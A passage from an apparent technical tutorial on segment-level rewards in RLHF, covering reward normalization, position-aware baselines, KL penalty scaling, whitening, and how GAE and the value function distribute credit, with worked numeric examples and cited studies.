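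Normalization sets the zero point by convention, giving an average segment from the calibration set a reward of 0. A higher zero point gives every ordinary segment a negative reward. Gao and colleagues deliberately do this with the threshold in their Clip method. On synthetic solutions padded with repeated text, the returns fell further as the repetition got longer.

Cheng and colleagues list several failures, including a model that wrote its whole solution as a single step. Subtracting a positive baseline once per step would reward this behavior, since fewer steps mean fewer subtractions. To avoid this, they compute the baseline per token and divide by the maximum generation length instead of each response's own length.

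### Making the sum match what the reward model learned

A more direct remedy is to make the rewards sum to the quantity in the reward model's training loss. Dividing each segment reward by m turns the sum into the average, so a constant c in every segment reward adds c to the total for any response, regardless of length. When Yin and colleagues gave the policy this average as a single reward at the end, the policy scored only 27.15, so matching the objective wasn't enough to get the benefit of segment rewards. They didn't test spreading the same average over the segments.

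Cheng and colleagues faced a similar mismatch. People who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its worst step, whereas reinforcement learning adds the steps up. They multiply each step reward by a weight that is largest for the lowest reward:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here T is a temperature. As it approaches 0, the sum of the new rewards approaches the minimum of the old ones, which in the example is −0.5, the score of the clumsy opening. With T = 1, the example's three segment rewards become about −0.32, +0.14 and +0.13, which add up to −0.05.

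This also removes the arbitrary constant, although Cheng and colleagues don't make that argument. Adding c to every reward leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor exp(−c/T) cancels. The weights add up to 1, so the total rises by c regardless of the number of steps in the response.

They report that training with plain sums collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with the minimum reached accuracy comparable to that of models trained on checked final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. The minimum suits mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution, but it is less suitable for conversational answers because one dull phrase would determine the value of the whole response.

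Score differences don't need centring. If a scorer's outputs for all partial texts are 5 too high, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, as in the sentence rewards of Qiu and colleagues. Subtracting a mean would bring the length incentive back. The three differences in the example average 0.37, so after centring, splitting any segment in two would lower the total reward by 0.37 even though the text hadn't changed. Code can still divide the differences by a constant, but it should not subtract their mean.

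### Whether the positional mean protects a greeting

Yin and colleagues' case for position-aware normalization is that a greeting no longer gets a negative reward. That is true of the greeting's own reward, but the incentive to leave it out doesn't go away. Ignoring the deviations for a moment, the code subtracts

Mean(1/m) + Mean(2/m) + … + Mean(1)

from a response with m segments, and this sum depends only on m. With the invented coefficients it is 6.04 for ten segments and 5.51 for nine. Dropping the opening therefore reduces the subtraction by 0.53, which is close to the figure for an average segment and far from the −0.15 that is typical of an opening.

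Suppose every segment of a ten-segment response scores exactly the fitted mean for its position. If the policy leaves out the greeting and the other nine segments keep their raw scores, the total normalized reward rises by 0.94 with the global constants and by 1.06 with the position-aware formula. The global constants give the greeting a negative reward, so removing it raises the total. The position-aware formula gives the greeting 0, but the shortened response still gets a higher total because its first segment has some substance and is normalized against greetings.

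The positional mean probably helps because of how PPO learns. Early in training, the value function may not have learned that openings score lower than later segments. GAE with λ below 1 then counts the −0.94 on the greeting almost in full but the later positive rewards only in part, so even an ordinary greeting gets a negative advantage. With the position-aware formula, every segment in an ordinary response gets a reward of about 0, so the value function has no such pattern to learn. This explanation fits the large gap in the ablation, but Yin and colleagues didn't test it.

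### Zero indices and vanishing deviations

If segment indices start at 0, as they do in many programming languages, the first segment has p = 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Mean(p) and Std(p) are both infinite and the normalized reward is not a number (NaN), which is easy to notice. A common guard is to add a tiny value such as 10⁻⁸ inside the logarithm, but this hides the error and leaves a bad reward. With the invented coefficients, the mean would be −8.2 and the deviation −1.04, so a raw opening reward of 0.4 would become −8.3. Counting from 1 avoids both problems and gives the last segment p = 1, as the fit assumes.

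A straight line for the deviation can also cross zero at a legitimate position. If w_σ is positive, this happens at

p = exp(−b_σ / w_σ)

With b_σ = 0.8 and w_σ = 0.1, the first segment's standard deviation would stay positive unless the response had about 3,000 segments or more. Yin and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 100 segments of average length, so coefficients like these would be safe. With w_σ = 0.2, the standard deviation would turn negative at about 55 segments. A first segment whose reward is 0.5 above the mean for its position would then get a normalized reward of about +28 in a response with 50 segments and about −26 in one with 60.

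Clipping the normalized reward would limit the size of such an error but leave the reward with the wrong sign. Setting a positive minimum for Std(p) prevents both problems, as does fitting the logarithm of the standard deviation, because its exponential is always positive.

The data are also sparse near p = 0. A position such as 1/37 occurs only in responses whose number of segments is a multiple of 37, whereas p = 1 occurs in every response. A position with a single observation has a standard deviation of 0, whatever the true spread. Yin and colleagues don't describe weighting positions by their number of observations. Without weights, many rare positions in long responses could lower the fitted deviation. Grouping positions into ten or twenty bins before the fit would give each point a reasonable sample.

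### The same opening in a longer response

Because p is a segment's position divided by the number of segments in the finished response, the segment's normalized reward depends on how many segments the policy writes after it. For example, a first segment with a raw reward of 0.4 has p = 1/3 in a three-segment response. The fitted mean there is 0.45 and the deviation is 0.69, so the normalized reward is −0.07. In a ten-segment response, the same segment with the same raw reward has p = 0.1, a mean of −0.15 and a deviation of 0.57, so its normalized reward is +0.97.

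Yin and colleagues' reward model doesn't use later text to score a segment. With final-token placement, its raw scores would therefore give every token full credit for its segment, but the normalized scores are not guaranteed to do so.

The effect is clearest when the policy can either stop or continue. Suppose every segment in a ten-segment response has a normalized reward of 0, and the policy could add an eleventh segment with a raw reward of 0.8. The new segment would be last, so its normalized reward would be (0.8 − 1.0)/0.8 = −0.25. Adding it would also lower p for the other ten segments, which lowers their fitted means and raises their normalized rewards by 0.68 in total. The response's total reward would rise by 0.43. But the 0.68 goes to earlier tokens, so the return-to-go from the eleventh segment includes only the −0.25. PPO would therefore make the eleventh segment less likely,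 even though adding it increases the total PPO is supposed to maximize.

With these coefficients, the error favours stopping early. That would be consistent with the ablation, where the position-aware normalizer produced shorter answers. The direction depends on the sign of w_μ, though, so a reward model that scores openings higher than endings would push towards longer answers.

A normalizer could avoid the problem by using only what is known when the segment ends, such as its index j or the number of tokens so far. The reward would then not depend on what came next. But the normalizer would use the same mean for the fourth segment of a short answer, which may be a closing remark, as for the fourth segment of an essay. Yin and colleagues chose a relative position because the length of a sampled response is random, and they didn't compare it with an absolute one.

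### When the policy leaves the calibration data

Yin and colleagues estimate the coefficients once, before PPO begins, from responses in a preference dataset. The policy's own responses may differ from these at the start, and PPO then trains the policy to score higher. If training succeeds, the average normalized reward rises above 0. This brings back the constant per-segment reward that normalization removed, so PPO favors longer responses more strongly as the policy improves by the reward model's standard. For example, if an ordinary segment's normalized reward is +0.3, a response with 60 such segments gets 18 before the KL penalties, and a response with 30 gets 9.

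The published results show no sign of a runaway. Answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,473 to 2,257 characters during training, but they grew almost as much, to 2,164, with a response-level reward, where the number of segments can't affect the reward. A longer run or a smaller KL penalty might give a different result. Plotting the average normalized reward at each position during training would reveal any drift early.

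Updating the statistics as the policy changes would prevent this problem. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. Yin and colleagues' Phi-3-mini policy saw each prompt only twice, with one response each time, so per-prompt statistics would have had almost no data. There would be plenty of data to keep running statistics for each range of p instead. Updating these statistics would also change the rewards while the value function was learning to predict them, so the statistics would have to change slowly.

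Methods that sample several responses to each prompt can compute the normalization statistics from those responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does this for step rewards in GRPO. It pools the rewards for every step of every response to a prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) describes variants for other algorithms without a value function. Its REINFORCE++ variant pools the segment rewards across the batch, and its ReMax variant subtracts the mean segment reward of one extra response, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable token.

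Pooling keeps the zero point up to date but uses a single mean for all positions, and these algorithms have no value function to correct for differences between positions. In the ordinary ten-segment response above, the opening gets −0.94 and the remaining segments sum to about +0.94. Every token in the second segment would therefore start with an advantage of about +0.94, however ordinary the text. A positional mean would remove this offset, so position-aware normalization may help more in GRPO than in PPO.

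Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which come out about the same as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the second group is nearly a tie. In its test with finely graded rewards, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. Those rewards were for whole responses. Std(p) is estimated from thousands of segments, so a tie among three responses won't shrink it. But dividing by Std(p) does change how much a segment counts depending on its position. With the invented coefficients, a difference of 0.2 in raw reward becomes 0.35 in the first of ten segments and 0.25 in the last.

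### Normalizing after the rewards are on the tokens

Some PPO code standardizes token rewards a second time, within each batch, an operation known as whitening. According to Ivison and colleagues' comparison of implementations, the code that Wu and colleagues used for their sentence and sub-sentence rewards normalizes the rewards and whitens them too. Huang and colleagues print an optional version that is meant to leave the mean unchanged. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back:

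r ← (r − mean)/std + mean

This preserves the average reward but makes zero rewards nonzero. Under final-token placement, the twelve token rewards in the example have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Each of the nine tokens with no reward gets −0.09/0.35 + 0.09, or about −0.17. In a large batch with the same statistics, each additional token without a reward would lower a response's total reward by 0.17, so the code would add a length penalty that is in neither the reward model nor the segment normalizer. Only dividing by the standard deviation would keep the zero rewards at zero.

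Padding can also distort the statistics. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) normalize token rewards across four responses to the same prompt. Their code fills the unused positions after a short response with a reward, computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole padded array, and only then masks the padding. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 400, the shorter one contributes at least 300 entries that belong to no token. The same mistake is easy to make with segments, since responses differ in how many they have. Applying the mask before computing the statistics prevents it.

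## Balancing segment rewards against the per-token KL penalty

Once the normalized segment rewards are on their tokens, the code subtracts a KL charge from each token. For token i in segment j, the combined reward is

rᵢ = wᵢ · Rⱼ − β · [ log π(yᵢ | sᵢ) − log π_ref(yᵢ | sᵢ) ]

where wᵢ is the token's share of the segment reward and the bracket is the log-ratio, written k in earlier formulas. Suppose β = 0.05 and the log-ratio is 0.2 on every token of the twelve-token example, so the policy gives each token about 1.22 times the probability that the reference model gives it. Each token then pays 0.01, and the response pays 0.12.

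| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token placement | −0.01 | −0.51 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.59 | 0.98 |
| Even split | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.98 |

When each segment's reward is placed on its final token, nine of the twelve tokens receive only the KL penalty. With ten-token segments, nine in every ten would. These tokens still get credit for the text because PPO learns from the return-to-go, which is 1.50 at token 3 in both rows. But the segment reward has to propagate back to them from the end of the segment, while the KL penalty is applied directly at each token.

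The KL penalty is easy to omit by accident when converting segment rewards into per-token rewards. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, write the usual reward vector as [−KL₁, −KL₂, …, R − KLₙ] and their own token-level version as [R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ]. Implementing the second vector literally would mean training without a KL penalty, unless the loss contained one.

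### Why the same β is weaker with segment rewards

The best policy for the combined objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(R_total / β)

where R_total is the sum of the response's segment rewards. This is a standard result, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. With β = 0.05, if one response's total is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every total by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5.

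Segment rewards multiply the totals in just this way. A single normalized response-level reward has a standard deviation of 1. If a response has S segments, each with a normalized reward of variance 1, and the average correlation between two of them is c, then the standard deviation of the total is

√( S + S(S − 1)c )

If S segment rewards have equal variance, the standard deviation of their sum is √S times that of a single segment reward when they are independent, and S times when they are perfectly correlated. For 25 segments, the factor is 5 with independent rewards, about 12 with a correlation of 0.2, and 25 with perfect correlation. The KL penalty for the same text doesn't change. A β of 0.05 that suited a response-level reward with the same standard deviation as one segment reward would therefore act like 0.01, about 0.004, or 0.002 in these three cases.

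Some of that correlation is harmless because it comes from differences between prompts, and the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. For example, if every answer to a hard question scores low, the segment scores within each answer will be correlated across the dataset. The spread among responses to the same prompt competes with the KL penalty, so it is the spread to measure before choosing β.

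Score differences are an exception, because their total doesn't grow with the number of segments. The total stays on the same scale as a response-level reward unless the code divides each difference by its own standard deviation. Still, when Wu and colleagues searched for detoxification settings, they chose a smaller β for score differences than for the single reward, so scale is evidently not the only reason to search for β again.

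Repeating a segment's reward on each of its n tokens weakens the penalty further, because it is like dividing β by n. Splitting the reward evenly doesn't change the total reward or the best policy, but every token after the segment's first gets credit for only part of the reward. On average, a token gets credit for (n + 1)/(2n) of it, or 55% for ten tokens. For choices that affect only their own segment, an even split over ten tokens therefore acts on average as if β were nearly twice as large, and for the last token as if it were ten times as large.

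### The values that researchers chose

Yin and colleagues used β = 0.01, the default in the library they built on. Ivison and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and chose 0.05 with 13-billion-parameter reward models and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter ones. The two papers' values aren't on a common scale because Ivison and colleagues gave PPO one unnormalized reward per response. Their choice also reflects how far they could trust the reward model. When they lowered β, overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller reward model but held up better with the larger one.

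Yin and colleagues list separate value-clipping settings for their response-level runs but only one β, apparently used for both kinds of run. Their trained policy's Arena-Hard answers averaged 593 tokens, or roughly 59 segments of ten tokens. If training responses were similar in length, the KL penalty was roughly 8 to 59 times weaker relative to the segment rewards than to the single response-level reward. Ivison and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest at the lowest β they plotted, so a weaker penalty could account for some of the gain that Yin and colleagues attribute to segments.

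The weaker effective penalty probably doesn't account for all of the gain from segment rewards. Token rewards should have had the weakest effective penalty, with hundreds of rewards per response, but they did worse than segment rewards on all three benchmarks. Segment rewards also show little sign of the damage that an overly weak penalty usually does. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini scored 81.6 before PPO, 77.8 after training on response-level rewards and 86.7 after training on segment rewards. With segment rewards, its average over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, barely changed, from 70.79 to 70.98, though some individual scores fell, such as ARC, a set of science questions, from 64.76 to 62.71. A run with response-level rewards and a much smaller β would settle the question.

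### When the return is mostly future KL charges

*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* gives a different reason to worry about the balance. With one reward R at the end of a T-token response, the expected return after choosing token t is

Q(sₜ, yₜ) = E[ γ^(T−t) · R − β · (kₜ + γkₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−t)k_T) ]

The discount shrinks R according to its distance from token t, but the nearest KL penalties keep almost their full size. In a 200-token response with R = 1.1, a penalty of 0.01 per token and γ = 0.95, the first token's return contains 0.00004 from the reward and −0.20 from the penalties. At that token, PPO would learn almost entirely to stay close to the reference model. Raising γ helps, but the paper points out that this also makes the values harder to learn, because they then depend on a long and variable future.

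| γ | Reward's part of the first return | KL charges' part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00004 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | −0.87 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −2.00 |

Most RLHF code sets γ = 1, so the reward isn't discounted and the argument is much weaker. The KL penalties are still larger in the last row, because they grow with length and a response-level reward doesn't. This is less of a problem than the totals suggest, since subtracting the value function removes the predictable part of the penalties. The balance between the reward and the penalties depends on how much each varies with the choice of token.

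Segment rewards help a great deal when γ is below 1 because they reduce the discounting between a reward and earlier tokens. With γ = 0.95 and ten-token segments, the first token of a segment still gets 63% of a reward placed on the last token, while the KL penalties over those ten tokens total about 0.08. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so segment rewards mainly change the reward's scale. The sum of twenty independent segment rewards has a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 1 for a single reward, and a smaller β would shift the balance against the KL penalty just as well. Distance can still matter at γ = 1 through GAE, where λ below 1 also favours nearby rewards.

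### Normalizing or whitening after the charges are in

Yin and colleagues normalize the segment rewards before subtracting the KL penalty, which gives β a fixed meaning. With β = 0.05, each unit of the log-ratio k subtracts 0.05 standard deviations of segment reward, whatever the reward model's scale. Dividing the combined reward by σ instead gives (R − μ − βk)/σ, which scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor. If a second reward model's outputs were twice as large, the penalty would still count for half as much relative to the reward, even after the division.

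Whitening the combined token rewards has the same limitation, and the version that restores the mean still acts as a length penalty. Its formula can be rewritten as

(r − m)/s + m = (1/s) · [ r − m(1 − s) ]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards in the batch. The factor 1/s leaves the balance alone. The term m(1 − s), however, comes off every token, whether or not the policy has drifted. Using the example's numbers for a whole batch, m is 0.082. Under final-token placement s is 0.35, and each token pays an extra 0.053, about five times its KL charge. Under an even split s is only 0.17, and the extra charge is 0.068. The size of the length penalty therefore depends on the placement, and a comparison of the two placements would partly measure it. If KL charges pushed the mean below zero while s stayed below 1, the term would change sign and pay the policy for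 writing more.

The problem is worse in GRPO, which normalizes rewards within a group of responses to one prompt. Suppose four responses are all correct and their total KL penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Every advantage would be zero without the penalties, but with them normalization gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as if some answers had been right and others wrong. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that group normalization makes the objective a nonlinear function of the success rate on a prompt, so adding KL penalties before normalizing changes what GRPO optimizes. When they did so with three Qwen3 models, training collapsed each time. Adding the penalties to the reward is valid in PPO with fixed calibration statistics, because its objective is linear in the reward.

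### Putting the penalty in the loss

The alternative is to leave the KL charges out of the rewards and add an estimate of the divergence to the loss that PPO minimizes. Two estimates are in common use. The first, k1, is the log-ratio itself. The second, k3, is

k3 = u − 1 − log u, with u = π_ref / π

For a log-ratio of +0.2, k1 is 0.2 and k3 is about 0.019. For −0.2, k1 is −0.2 and k3 is about 0.021. Both estimators average to the true KL divergence over tokens that the policy samples, but k3 is never negative and is usually less noisy.

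A good estimate of the divergence doesn't necessarily have a good gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient on average, stable training | Gradient averages zero, unstable in some runs |
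| k3 | Biased gradient, partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient, stable training |

With k1 in the loss, the reference model's probability is a constant, so the gradient is that of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The term therefore adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. Using k3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference model, but it follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, one token at a time. The collapses with k3 in the reward are a reason not to replace the log-ratio in the segment-reward code's reward vector with k3, even though k3 is less noisy.

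Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative lead averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. The collapses Yao and colleagues reported don't contradict this, because Shah and colleagues used a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by a group's standard deviation.

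Yao and colleagues point out that a KL penalty in the loss misses how a token affects later KL penalties by changing the text that follows it. The return-to-go includes those later penalties, whereas a loss term at token t covers only token t. Suppose token 3 of the example opens an unusual phrasing that raises the log-ratio on each of the nine later tokens from 0.2 to 0.5. With the penalty in the reward, token 3's return falls by 9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.135. A penalty in the loss would not count this increase against token 3.

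They repair this in GRPO by computing each token's advantage from the task reward alone and then subtracting β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. In their tests, a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method beat k3 in the loss on all six benchmarks, including by 63.9% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it won on only two of the six and lost by 41.1% to 46.5% on the same AIME problems.

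*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid variant of PPO that puts the current token's divergence, computed over the whole vocabulary, in the policy objective and keeps the later divergences in the return. This covers both parts of the penalty and removes the sampling noise from the current token's part. The paper proves that the variant is equivalent to a new value-based method, which optimized the combined objective about as well as ordinary PPO in tests with 1-billion-parameter models. A judge model preferred the new method's outputs, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of where the KL term goes.

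Many implementations, including that of Ivison and colleagues, standardize the advantages in each batch. With segment rewards, putting the KL penalty in the loss then means β needs no correction for the number of segments or for repetition, because the advantages always have a standard deviation of 1. A penalty in the rewards is rescaled along with the segment rewards, so the number of segments still affects the balance. But late in training, real differences between responses may be small, and standardizing enlarges them relative to a penalty in the loss. That penalty also lacks the probability ratio ρ, which corrects the rest of the objective for the change in policy during repeated passes over a batch.

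In PPO with segment rewards, the per-token KL penalty belongs in the reward. The return-to-go then includes the penalties on later tokens, and the k1 estimator gives the correct gradient when used this way.

### What to log

A training log should record both the sum of the log-ratios for each response, before multiplication by β, and the average per token. The sum rises when responses get longer, even if the policy has drifted no further on any given token. In the example, the sum is 2.4 and the average is 0.2.

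The log should also record the total task reward and the total KL penalty separately. Their averages, 1.1 and 0.12 in the example, are a poor guide to which has more influence on the policy. The standard deviation of each across several responses to the same prompt is a better measure. Yin and colleagues sample one response per prompt, so measuring this in their setup would require repeated samples from a small fixed set of prompts. If the total task reward varies ten times as much after a switch from response-level to segment rewards, β should rise about tenfold to restore the old balance. Alternatively, an adaptive controller can adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, although Ivison and colleagues note that most recent implementations use a fixed β.

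Logging k3 next to k1 is useful because the average of k1 can dip below zero by chance in a small batch. If the k1 average stays below zero for many batches, the text probably doesn't come from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and computing log-ratios at 1.0 can have this effect. Training libraries often also log the divergence between the policy before and after an update, which measures the size of that step and can stay small while the policy moves far from the reference model.

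When the penalty is too strong, the divergence stays near zero and the task reward stays flat. A penalty that is too weak lets both keep climbing while results on outside tests get worse. Those tests can disagree, however. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, lowering β raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate but reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics, so tracking only the win rate would have made the weaker penalty look like an improvement.

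## Effects on the value function and generalized advantage estimation

Once the code has combined the segment rewards with the KL penalties, PPO turns the per-token rewards into advantages. It starts with a one-step prediction error for each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the value function's prediction before token t, and V(sₜ₊₁) is its prediction with that token added to the text. After the last token the value is 0. The error is positive when the token's reward plus the new prediction comes to more than the old prediction. GAE then adds up these errors from the token onward:

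Aₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ changes what PPO maximizes by giving later rewards less weight, while λ changes only how the advantage is estimated. With λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own error, so it relies heavily on the value function. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, all the predictions after the first cancel, which leaves the return-to-go minus V(sₜ). Lowering λ usually makes advantages less noisy but lets errors in the value function bias them. The weights in a long response add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of roughly 20 tokens, about the length of one long segment.

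Suppose that, under final-token placement in the twelve-token example, the predictions before tokens 3 to 7 are 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 0.6, and all later ones are exact. The errors for tokens 3 to 6 are −0.1, +0.2, +0.1 and +0.1 (the last is 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.5). Token 3's advantage is then −0.1 with λ = 0, so PPO makes the token less likely, but +0.27 with λ = 0.95 and +0.3 with λ = 1, so PPO makes it more likely.

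### The value function's targets

In the code Lambert presents, the value function's target at each token is the advantage plus the old prediction. With λ = 1, that sum is the return-to-go. Leaving out the KL penalties, a response-level reward gives every token in the twelve-token example the same target, 1.1. The table gives the targets for three ways of assigning segment rewards.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
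|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token placement | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Even split | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 1.35 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Repetition | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

When each segment's reward is placed on its final token, a plot of the value target against token number stays level within a segment and steps at the boundary, up after the bad opening and down after the good phrase. Splitting the reward evenly across the segment's tokens replaces each step with a ramp, which falls by 0.25 per token in the second segment. Repeating the full reward on every token makes that ramp four times as steep, and the curve starts at 6.6 instead of 1.1.

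The value function should stay flat within each segment and change at the boundaries, so it has to learn where the boundaries are. This is easy when punctuation marks them. The entropy boundaries that Yin and colleagues use are harder to locate, although the earlier text is enough in principle, because the starting model's uncertainty about the next token depends only on that text. Their value function starts from the same weights as the model that sets the boundaries, which may help.

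### Predictions in the middle of a segment

Halfway through a segment, the text so far does not determine the segment's final score, its length or the length of the full response. The value function can at best predict the average return over the ways the policy might continue.

Under an even split, the value function's target depends directly on the segment's length, whereas under final-token placement length matters only if it affects the score or what follows. Suppose a segment will score +1.0 and is equally likely to run to 6 or 12 tokens. Under an even split, the segment's remaining reward before its sixth token is 1/6 (0.17) if it is short and 7/12 (0.58) if it is long. The best prediction is 0.375, which is off by 0.21 in either case. Under final-token placement, the remaining reward is 1.0 in both cases, so the value function can predict it exactly.

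The response's length adds uncertainty wherever the rewards are placed, because each additional segment brings another reward. With position-aware normalization, a completed segment's reward also depends on how many segments the policy writes afterward, so the value function can't predict that reward exactly even at the segment's boundary.

Giving the value function the segment's true length as an extra input would bias the updates, although it would be easy to do because the training code has the finished response in memory. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for an extra input to be safe: given the text so far, it is independent of the token that the policy is about to choose. A reference answer and the number of tokens since the last boundary meet this condition, as does the raw score of a completed segment if the scorer reads only earlier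 text. Later tokens and the rewards they earn don't meet it, and neither does the segment's length, because the next token may end the segment.

In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, giving the value function permitted extra inputs improved training on all four reasoning tasks. Each response received only one reward, at the end, so a value function with extra inputs remains untested on segment rewards.

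### How far a reward reaches at λ = 0.95

Early in training, the value function may be close to useless. Lambert warns that starting it from a supervised model with a new, random output layer takes little compute but makes early training unstable.

We can simplify this phase by holding every prediction at zero. Each error then equals the token's reward, and the advantage is a sum of later rewards, each reduced by 5% per token of distance. The next table shows the fraction of a 20-token segment's reward that reaches some of its tokens.

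| Token in the segment | Final-token, λ = 0.95 | Even split, λ = 0.95 | Final-token, λ = 1 | Even split, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7th | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 14th | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 20th | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Under final-token placement, the reward is 19 tokens after the first token, so that token receives 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38, of it. Under an even split, the first token receives 0.64 of the reward, because part of the reward falls on that token and the rest is spread over the next 19. The even split gives more credit than final-token placement to only the first six tokens. Final-token placement gives more to every later token, and twenty times as much to the last.

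The reward's effect on text before the segment is its effect on the segment's first token, reduced by another 5% for each token of distance. An even split therefore affects all earlier text 1.7 times as much as placing the whole reward on the last token. For a ten-token segment, the first token receives 0.63 of the reward when it is placed on the last token and 0.80 when it is split evenly, so the ratio falls to about 1.3.

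When a 200-token response has a single reward at the end, that reward is 199 tokens ahead of the first token and reaches it at 0.00004 of its original size. This explains much of the appeal of segment rewards when the value function is poor. The difference between 0.38 and 0.64 is small by comparison.

### What an accurate value function restores

Suppose a 20-token segment gets a reward of −3 because its third token introduces a false name. If the value function predicts zero throughout, the reward is placed on the final token, and γλ = 0.95, then token 3 gets an advantage of −3 × 0.95¹⁷, or about −1.25. The later tokens get increasingly negative advantages, reaching −3 on the last, even though none of them could change the score.

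An accurate value function moves the blame to the right token. Say it predicts 0 before token 3 and −3 afterwards. Token 3's error is 0 + (−3) − 0 = −3, and because a token's own error has weight 1, λ doesn't shrink it. The next 16 errors are zero. So is the error on the last token, where the −3 finally arrives and the prediction of −3 disappears. Tokens 4 to 20 all get an advantage of 0. (Tokens 1 and 2 get some blame in this particular response, but it averages out over the other ways token 3 could have gone.)

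Under an even split, each token carries −0.15. Token 3's error is −2.7, the sum of its own −0.15 and the −2.55 still to come. An accurate value function therefore recovers all the credit that λ removed, but not the remaining −0.3, which the split assigns to the two tokens before token 3.

Venkatraman and colleagues state that an exact value function keeps the policy gradient unbiased even when λ is below 1. Setting λ = 1 keeps it unbiased even when the value function is wrong, though a bad value function makes the gradient noisier. Their analysis uses a single final reward. *SocialRL* (2026) covers rewards at several steps and likewise finds that, with λ = 1 and exact values, the advantage estimate reduces to the return-to-go minus the value. It adds that this derivation doesn't establish unbiased updates for clipped PPO, an approximate value function or λ below 1 in general. Both arguments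 assume that a token can't affect rewards placed before it. Splitting a segment's reward evenly across its tokens violates this assumption at any λ.

### Whether zeros dilute a negative reward

Placing each segment's reward on its final token, with zeros on the other tokens, led to long answers. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the zeros diluting the very negative segment rewards in long responses. Zeros don't change an undiscounted sum, so any dilution must come from λ, the value function or the averaging in the loss.

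At λ = 1, every token in the segment gets the full penalty when it is placed on the final token, and about half of it on average when it is split evenly across the segment. This is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

λ = 0.95 with a poor value function is more favourable to it. A policy that has just finished one segment can stop or begin another, and the first token of the new segment records that choice. A reward of −3 on a 20-token segment reaches this token as −1.13 under final-token placement and −1.92 under an even split. So final-token placement really would discourage long answers less, at the token where the policy decides to continue. The same shrinkage applies to good segments, though, which encourage the policy to go on, so the effect on length depends on which kind dominates. Yin and colleagues' observation that long responses contained very negative segments makes the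 penalties a plausible winner.

Their table of PPO settings doesn't list λ. They mostly kept their library's defaults, and Lambert gives 0.95 as the typical choice, but the explanation depends on the actual value. Repeating the final-token run with λ = 1 would test it directly, since answers that stayed as long would rule out λ as the cause.

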